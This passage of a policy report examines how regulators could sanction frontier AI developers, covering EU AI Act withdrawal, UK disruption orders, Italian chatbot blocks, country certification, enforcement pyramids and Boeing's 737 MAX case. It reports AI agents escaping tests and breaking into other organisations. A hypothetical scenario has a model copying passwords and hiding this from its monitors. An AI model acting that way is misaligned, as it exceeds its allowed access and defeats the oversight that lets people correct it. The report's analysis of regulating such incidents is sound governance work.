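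The inquiry then focused on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews). In early November, the AI Office asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

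By early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. It is not known to have asked any developer to withdraw a model.

The two cases may depend on the act's exemption for research and testing before release. Constantin reports that some lawyers conclude the exemption covers the summer's tests, but Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

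Even if the Commission wins that argument, withdrawal is an awkward remedy for an unsafe test, because a company cannot withdraw a model it has never released. The Commission could try to keep the new model off the European market, but the company could still test it in California, and an escaped agent could attack a European company whether or not Europeans can buy the model. Withdrawing the company's older models would put more pressure on it, but might be disproportionate if those models were safe.

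### What the developer would have to do

Article 3 of the AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, but not for the models inside them. Withdrawal means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting a system back from the businesses that use it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. The Commission will have to adapt these definitions, which were written for products, to models.

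Withdrawing a car from the market stops dealers from selling it, while a recall brings back the ones already sold. The two are almost the same for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because customers never receive a copy. The developer can end both new sales and existing use by refusing connections from Europe. Anthropic showed how quickly a developer can cut off access in June, when it turned off two models worldwide to comply with the American export order. Some Europeans would get around a regional block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, but few large businesses would build a service that relied on one.

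Withdrawing a model is harder when other companies have built products on it. If a Spanish hospital's scheduling software relies on a model on the developer's servers, the software stops working when the developer cuts the connection. The software company may be able to switch to another model within days, or it may need months to test a replacement. The Commission could limit the disruption by banning sales to new customers immediately and giving existing customers a deadline to stop using the model. If the software company runs a licensed copy on its own machines, the developer would need a contract that lets it demand deletion and a way to verify it.

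A developer that releases a model's weights for anyone to download cannot control what happens to the copies. Meta gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them obey a recall, 100 people still have working copies, and any of them can upload the model again.

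The act does not excuse these developers from its main safety duties. Arab48 explains that some exemptions for open-source models do not apply to those with systemic risk. But after release, the Commission can ask the developer only to take down its own copy and stop updating it. National authorities could act against companies that offer products built on the model, and the sites that host it might agree to remove it. These steps would make the model harder to find and discourage respectable businesses from using it, but they would barely affect a criminal who already had the weights. The Commission's best chance with open weights is therefore to act before release, which makes its disputed power to order interim measures much more important.

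### Britain's business disruption measures

If a developer had no offices or assets in Europe, it might ignore both the withdrawal and the fine. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 deals with uncooperative foreign companies by letting a court give orders to the businesses they depend on. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can apply for two kinds of order:

| Order | Who must act | Main extra condition |
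|---|---|---|
| Service restriction order | Payment companies, advertising services, search engines | None |
| Access restriction order | Internet providers, app stores | A service restriction order has not prevented significant harm in Britain, or would not be enough |

For either order, Ofcom must show that the company is still breaking a duty under the act. It must also show that the company has disobeyed Ofcom's final decision or would probably do so, or that the risk of harm justifies going to court without a final decision. The court must find the order appropriate and proportionate. It can make an interim order if a breach is likely and the danger is too serious to wait for proof.

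No court was known to have made such an order by the end of 2025, when the act's main duties had been enforceable for about nine months. Ofcom had tried fines first, and in October 2025 it fined 4chan, a US-based company, £20,000 for failing to answer information requests. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. Such a company has little to fear from a fine, but it could lose British users if internet providers blocked it.

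These orders would rarely help with the engineer's warning, because letting a model escape from a test does not breach the Online Safety Act. The act covers websites where people share content, search engines and pornography services, so a chatbot that offers none of these may fall outside it. When Ofcom opened an investigation in January 2026 over sexual images made with the chatbot Grok, it was into the social network X, where people were sharing them.

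The EU could still copy the mechanism. The AI Act contains no general power to make payment companies or app stores stop serving a model developer. Such a power would let the Commission do more against a developer that sold subscriptions from abroad and ignored the Commission's decisions. It would work less well against a developer whose largest customers paid by bank transfer.

### Two national blocks in Italy

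Italy has acted against chatbots much faster than the AI Act's ordinary procedure would allow. On 30 March 2023, its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The Garante used its emergency powers under European privacy law and had not finished investigating. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training ChatGPT on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day.

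In April the Garante told OpenAI what it would have to change. The company published more information about its use of data, gave people a way to object to that use and added an age check, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April after a four-week block. The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024, but a court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026. The temporary block therefore changed the company's conduct within a month, more than a year and a half before the Garante issued the fine.

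The block also disrupted programmers' work. Kreitmeir and Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe. The Italians' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around blocks, so some of the recovery may have come from people evading the order.

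The Chinese company DeepSeek was less cooperative. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked it what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but some people in Italy could still use the website.

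DeepSeek's dispute with the Garante has not been resolved as clearly as ChatGPT's was. Italy's competition authority separately objected that DeepSeek did not adequately warn users about false answers, and it closed that case around the start of 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings. The Garante's order did not restrict the model itself. DeepSeek had released the weights of its R1 model, and Microsoft had begun to offer R1 on its own cloud the day before the order.

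Both cases concerned privacy, which gave the Garante a legal ground that an unsafe test would not. The Garante would also find it harder to act alone against OpenAI today, because the company has since established its European business in Ireland, whose regulator now leads oversight of its compliance with EU privacy law.

### Certifying countries

All these measures target one company at a time, and a developer might respond by moving to a country with weaker rules and selling from there. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying whole countries instead. A new international organisation would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and check whether each country had adopted and enforced them. Participating countries would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell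 those countries AI chips.

A country could be required to impose these bans to be certified itself. Each new member would then make staying outside more expensive, because outsiders would lose another market. The organisation would not need to inspect every developer, since each government would supervise its own.

Aviation already works partly like this. The United States checks whether other governments supervise their airlines to international standards. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until it restored the country's rating in September 2023. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that listing reduces capital flows into a country by an average of 7.6% of its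 GDP. However, aviation and banking regulators had already agreed on standards to check against, and governments have not agreed on any for frontier AI.

Trade law is one obstacle, because World Trade Organization (WTO) members generally may not ban imports from some members and allow the same goods from others. There are exceptions for protecting health and national security. In the closest precedent, the United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, partly because it demanded essentially the same programme everywhere and had negotiated seriously with only some countries. In 2001 the Appellate Body accepted a revised version that allowed other methods if they worked as well. An AI scheme would be more likely to survive a challenge if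 it judged countries by results and let all of them apply on equal terms. Restricting online access to a model would also raise questions under the WTO's separate agreement on services.

Even a lawful ban could provoke retaliation. China restricted exports of rare earths, which chip and car makers need, during its trade dispute with the United States in 2025. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase those tensions. A small country might choose not to insist on a certificate if doing so risked a trade war with China or the United States.

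Evasion would be easiest for ordinary goods. A drug designed with an uncertified country's model looks like any other drug at customs, so inspectors would have to trust the manufacturer's records. An exporter could also route products through a certified country. Online services are easier to identify, but users can reach them through VPNs, and smugglers already move restricted chips.

As of 2026, no international body certifies countries in this way. The nearest attempt for chips was a January 2025 American rule that sorted countries into groups with different limits on advanced chip imports. It grouped them mainly by security and their relations with the United States, not by how well they regulated AI developers, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May. The EU AI Act applies to any developer that sells in Europe but includes no assessment of the developer's home country. Seán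 Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal, now chairs the act's scientific panel. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the EU is looking at a global AI deal now that the American midterm elections are over.

The United States might fail certification because it has no federal statute on frontier AI safety. The organisation would have to decide whether laws in a few states were enough. If it decided they were not, participating countries would have to either ban products from the country where most of the leading developers are based or make an exception that every other applicant would also demand.

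## Which sanction to use, and in what order

Regulators with several sanctions available usually start with a mild one and save the harshest for companies that refuse to cooperate. This order works for a late transparency report, but it can be too slow for an unsafe test that is already running.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) describes enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators settle most cases at the base by persuading or warning the company. If it does not respond, they move up to a fine, then to restrictions on what it may do, and finally to excluding it from the market. They move back down once it cooperates.

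In their chapter "The Benign Big Gun," Ayres and Braithwaite expected that a regulator with a severe sanction in reserve would rarely need it. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, adds that people must also regard the authority as legitimate. Taxpayers who do, and who know it can coerce them, will generally comply when it persuades or educates them.

Suppose a regulator warns the engineer's employer to carry out its promised independent check before the next release, and the check would cost the company $100 million in profit. If the largest penalty it faces is SB 53's $1 million fine, it can ignore the warning. If it sees a 10% chance of being banned from the European market for a year, which would cost it $1.5 billion in profit, its expected loss from refusing is $150 million. It then does the check, and the regulator doesn't have to impose the ban. But if European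 hospitals depend on the company's models, the company may put the chance of a ban at only 1%. Its expected loss is then $15 million, which is less than the cost of the check, so it can ignore the warning.

SB 53 has no step above its fine. The EU comes closer to a full pyramid, since the Commission can ask questions, accept binding promises, impose fines and seek a model's withdrawal from the market. California could add a middle step by letting the Attorney General order an outside review of whether a company follows its framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes that companies commission such reviews voluntarily, and one of its options is to delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas.

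John Braithwaite's website lists studies that he considers evidence for the approach, including a 2016 review of research on corporate crime. The review found that combining measures was more promising than using any single one. This supports having a range of sanctions, but it does not show that regulators should escalate through them one step at a time.

*Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) compares the pyramid with rival approaches, including one that directs enforcement according to risk. Risk matters particularly for frontier AI because gradual escalation assumes that the company will get another chance to behave well, but an escaped model might do irreversible harm before the regulator reaches the second step.

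### Punishing a breach and stopping a danger

A fine punishes a company for something it did, while a stop order prevents harm it may be about to cause. The two need different evidence and work at different speeds.

| | Punishing a past breach | Stopping a present danger |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the company break a legal duty? | Could serious harm follow if nothing changes? |
| Proof | More likely than not for most civil fines; beyond reasonable doubt for a crime | Credible evidence of the risk, with a prompt review afterwards |
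| Speed | Months or years | Hours or days |
| When it ends | When the company has paid | When the danger has passed |
| Examples | SB 53's fine; a criminal penalty | Grounding an aircraft; suspending a model |

Officials can act on weaker evidence when they temporarily halt a dangerous model than when they impose a large fine. If the model turns out to be safe, a week's halt loses the company a week's sales, but people may die if officials wait for certainty about a dangerous one. A large fine is harder to undo, and officials lose nothing by proving the breach first.

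Officials who use a stop order as punishment have no clear point at which to lift it, and a fine may come too late to stop a danger. But a concealed incident can justify both measures, because officials have little reason to believe a company that hid a failure when it says it has fixed the cause.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down.

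Insiders had raised concerns before either crash. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged his superiors to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes, although his warning did not concern MCAS. A report by the majority staff of the House transportation committee concluded that Boeing had dismissed or inadequately addressed internal concerns about MCAS (summarised in AirInsight, 2020). Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The warnings did not prevent the crashes, but they helped investigators afterwards.

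Some of the information had even reached the government. According to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), two Boeing pilots deceived the group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decided how much training airline pilots needed, although other Boeing employees had told different FAA officials that the software now operated in more situations. California could have a similar problem, because companies and employees report to different offices.

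#### The grounding

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China and the EU had already acted. It did not have to prove that anyone had committed a crime. It could have acted sooner, since it had estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime.

The grounding lasted 20 months, and regulators let the aircraft fly again after Boeing made the software less powerful, as Koenig and Durkin Richer reported in *Boeing will admit fraud charge to avoid criminal trial* (2024). In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion. The grounding was not meant as punishment, but it cost Boeing far more than any fine.

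#### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge if the company met certain conditions for three years. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion:

- $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, minus whatever Boeing had already paid them;
- $500 million for the victims' families;
- a criminal penalty of $243.6 million.

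The criminal penalty equalled what Boeing had saved by avoiding full flight-simulator training for pilots. Under the deterrence condition, a fine equal to the gain deters a company only if it is certain to be caught. The department also decided against an outside monitor, partly because it believed senior managers had not facilitated the deception.

On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Department of Justice ended, a panel blew off a MAX in flight. That May the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. In July Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million and accept a monitor, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, according to the chronology in the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

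The department then decided not to prosecute. The Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) raised the total criminal penalty to $487.2 million, including the sum Boeing had already paid. This was the legal maximum, twice the gain from the offense, but it would deter only a company that expected at least an even chance of having to pay it. Boeing also had to pay the families $444.5 million more and spend $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. It got a compliance consultant it could choose itself instead of a monitor, Fortune (2025) reported.

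O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", but that he had no authority to reject it (The Daily Record, *US appeals court upholds decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case*, 2026). The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that it could not review the merits of the dismissal at the families' request, and that Boeing's breach had made their challenge to the 2021 agreement moot. Their lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called that challenge premature in 2023. The court refused a rehearing in May 2026 (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). No individual went to prison. The department prosecuted one of the two pilots,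 and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

#### Why Boeing kept its contracts

American government contracts brought in 37% of Boeing's revenue in 2023, so debarment would have hurt it badly. "The government does not have an alternative to Boeing," the law professor John Coffee told Rosenblatt in *Why U.S. government may still do business with Boeing*. The proposed guilty plea did not address debarment and left the decision to each agency.

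The Air Force had faced the same difficulty with Boeing. The Los Angeles Times' *Flying in the Face of Reason* complained that, during the Air Force's ban on Boeing units in 2003, the company kept winning launches that only it could perform. In 2006 Boeing paid $615 million to settle charges that included using a rival's stolen information, and the Air Force cited a "compelling national interest" in letting it keep competing.

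The grounding was more credible than debarment because it was narrower. The FAA could ground one type of aircraft while airlines flew their older 737s and the Pentagon kept buying Boeing's military aircraft. Similarly, an authority that could not manage without an AI developer might still be able to suspend one of that developer's models.

### How harsh sanctions can discourage reports

An employee who owns shares in a developer may lose money if her own report leads to a sanction. The rule for when a person reports then becomes

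q × (a × S − d × E) + m > c

Here E is the value of her shares and d is the fraction by which a sanction would reduce it. The other symbols keep their earlier meanings, except that q now covers sanctions that produce no money, for which S is zero.

Suppose the engineer holds $10 million in vested shares, a little less than the average amount OpenAI staff sold in October 2025. If Europe banned her employer's main model and the share price fell by 20%, she would lose $2 million, and an award based on a percentage of fines would pay her nothing. A $600 million fine might lower the share price by 5% and cost her $500,000, but a 10% award would pay her $60 million. A ban, though harsher on the company, could therefore give her less reason to report than a fine. If her employer is listed, insider-trading law would normally forbid her to avoid the loss by selling before a material incident becomes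 public.

Her colleagues would lose money too. If 2,000 of them held as much as she does, a 20% fall would cost them $4 billion in total, and some might blame her. Beri and Baker found that social pressure discouraged between 47% and 77% of the whistleblowers they studied.

They found much less evidence that people are deterred by the organisation's likely losses, which discouraged only two of the 30 whistleblowers. But the sample leaves out people who kept quiet, perhaps to protect their shares, and 43% of the cases involved government bodies, which have no shares.

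### Credit for companies that confess

A company has a similar choice when it discovers its own violation. If it confesses, it pays R for certain. If it hides the violation, it pays F with probability p. It saves money by confessing if

R < p × F

To persuade a company to confess, the authority must reduce the penalty by more than 1 − p, where p is the chance of discovery. With a one-in-five chance of discovery and a $600 million fine, the company will confess only if confessing costs less than $120 million, a discount of over 80%. If safer reporting by employees raises the chance of discovery to one half, a discount of just over 50% is enough. The same reasoning applies to exclusion. A company that would lose its contracts even if it confessed would have a strong reason to hide the incident.

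Since May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division has generally promised not to prosecute companies that voluntarily disclose a crime, cooperate and fix the problem, unless aggravating circumstances exist. If an employee reports a crime both to the company and to the department, the company can still qualify by disclosing it to the department within 120 days of the internal report, which gives managers a reason to act on the report promptly. In 2021 Boeing received no credit for disclosure because it had not disclosed in time, and only partial credit for cooperation because it had frustrated the investigation for the first six months.

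Antitrust law offers a bigger reward. The first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can avoid criminal charges altogether, so each member has a reason to confess first. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Nathan Miller estimated that this policy cut the rate of cartel formation by 59% and raised the rate of detection by 62%. A developer that hides its own incident usually has no partner who might confess first, but its employees might report it. A law could offer full credit only if the company confessed before an employee's report reached the authorities.

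To encourage people in aviation to report their own mistakes, NASA accepts confidential accounts from pilots, mechanics and others. It removes their names and has no power to punish them. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it generally waives the penalty for anyone who reported within ten days, provided the mistake was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. An AI scheme could cover near misses in the same way, such as an agent reaching the edge of its test environment but not getting out. It should exclude deliberate concealment, as the aviation scheme does.

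SB 53 does not specify a lower fine for companies that report their own violations. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to take a developer's commitments into account when it sets a fine, but does not specify a reduction. If reductions are generous, a company might break the rules every year and treat the lower fine as a routine expense. A regulator could prevent this by refusing reductions for repeated violations.

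### A concealed incident

Suppose the engineer's employer uses a model for everyday internal work, and the model copies passwords to other systems and hides this from its monitors. Nobody designed a test to provoke this, and nobody is hurt. The company's safety team concludes that the event materially increased catastrophic risk, which makes it a critical safety incident under SB 53. Managers are about to raise money, so they don't report it and they keep the model in use. After 20 days, five days past the reporting deadline, the engineer tells California's Attorney General which logs show what the managers knew.

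The company has $20 billion in turnover and sells to European businesses and American agencies. Its government contracts contain no safety clause.

| Stage | Authority | Power that exists | Proposed or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | California | Subpoena the logs; ask a court for a temporary order under nuisance or consumer law, though this is untested | Missing: power to halt the model without a court |
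| First week | US federal government | Restrict foreign access through export controls, if national security justifies it | Proposed: stop order for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| First week | EU | Demand documents; keep the model off the market in an emergency, though the legal basis is disputed | Missing: power over internal use in California |
| First six months | California | Sue for up to $1 million per violation | Missing: daily fines |
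| First six months | US federal government | Investigate through the FTC or SEC, if the company misled customers or investors | Proposed: fines of up to $1 million a day |
| First six months | EU | Test the model; request restrictions or a withdrawal; accept binding commitments | Missing: power to switch off the model |
| After judgment or final decision | California | Collect the fine; enforce any changes the court ordered | Missing: fines that rise with revenue; an award for the engineer |
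| After judgment or final decision | US federal government | Debar the company, if officials find that they cannot trust it now | Missing: concealing an AI incident as a stated ground |
| After judgment or final decision | EU | Fine the company up to 3% of turnover | Missing: clear power to impose repeated penalties until it complies |

The Attorney General should first find out whether the danger continues. He could demand the logs at once and ask the company to suspend the model voluntarily while outside experts test its monitoring. If the company agreed, he would not need a stop order, and the case would then be about punishment. If it refused, he could ask a court to suspend that model's internal use and leave the company's other models running. His request would be stronger if the engineer's evidence showed that the model could still use the passwords.

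He could then seek up to $1 million for the missing report. If the company had also broken its framework and lied about the risk, the total might reach $3 million. That is little compared with what it could gain by closing a funding round before investors learned of the problem. A company that had promptly reported the problem itself should pay less, but this one waited until an employee did.

The EU could fine the company up to $600 million, but the Commission would need a different argument. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious property damage or a breach of fundamental rights. Because the deception harmed nobody, the company may not have had to report it in Europe. The Commission could instead argue that the company had failed to assess and reduce a systemic risk.

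American agencies could leave the contracts alone if the company reformed. If it hid a second incident, debarment would be much easier to justify.

This plan is weakest in the first week, because no American authority can be sure of stopping the model quickly. The engineer's report might reduce the immediate danger only if the company cooperated.

### Safeguards against political misuse

An official can also misuse a severe sanction just by threatening it. A 45-day halt would cost the $20 billion company nearly $2.5 billion in revenue if it lost all its sales. A President who disliked the company could demand an unrelated favour in return for not issuing the order.

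A law can make this harder by defining the danger precisely and requiring a written finding about a particular model. The June 2026 export order against Anthropic would have failed that test because it gave no reason. But definitions help only if judges read them narrowly, and two courts disagreed about how broadly to read the supply-chain laws the Pentagon used to exclude Anthropic. A statute could reduce the doubt by stating that public criticism and refusal of a contract term are never grounds for an order.

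Requiring a technical finding from independent experts would make it harder for an official to invent a danger. The official should not choose the experts, because he could pick ones who agree with him, and neither should the developer. A standing panel whose members serve fixed terms could appoint them. In an emergency, the experts could report a few days after the order, which would lapse if they found no serious risk.

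Outside experts bring their own risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also warn that employees may censor themselves in front of reviewers, although some employees tell reviewers things they have not told senior managers.

Court review protects a company from a wrongful sanction if it comes quickly enough, but it does much less to stop officials from going easy on a company they favour. In Boeing's case, a judge who thought the deal inadequate could not reject it, and the appeals court refused the families' request to review the dismissal. A politically connected AI developer could benefit from the same limits on court review. Congress could require officials to publish their reasons for dropping a case, and could let state attorneys general keep their power to sue, so that one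 official's decision would not end every case.

An expiry date forces an official to justify an order again, but it works only if each renewal requires new evidence. Otherwise, an official could extend the order indefinitely. An agency might also miss the deadline while the model is still dangerous, so the law could let a judge extend the order for a few days while the experts finish their tests.
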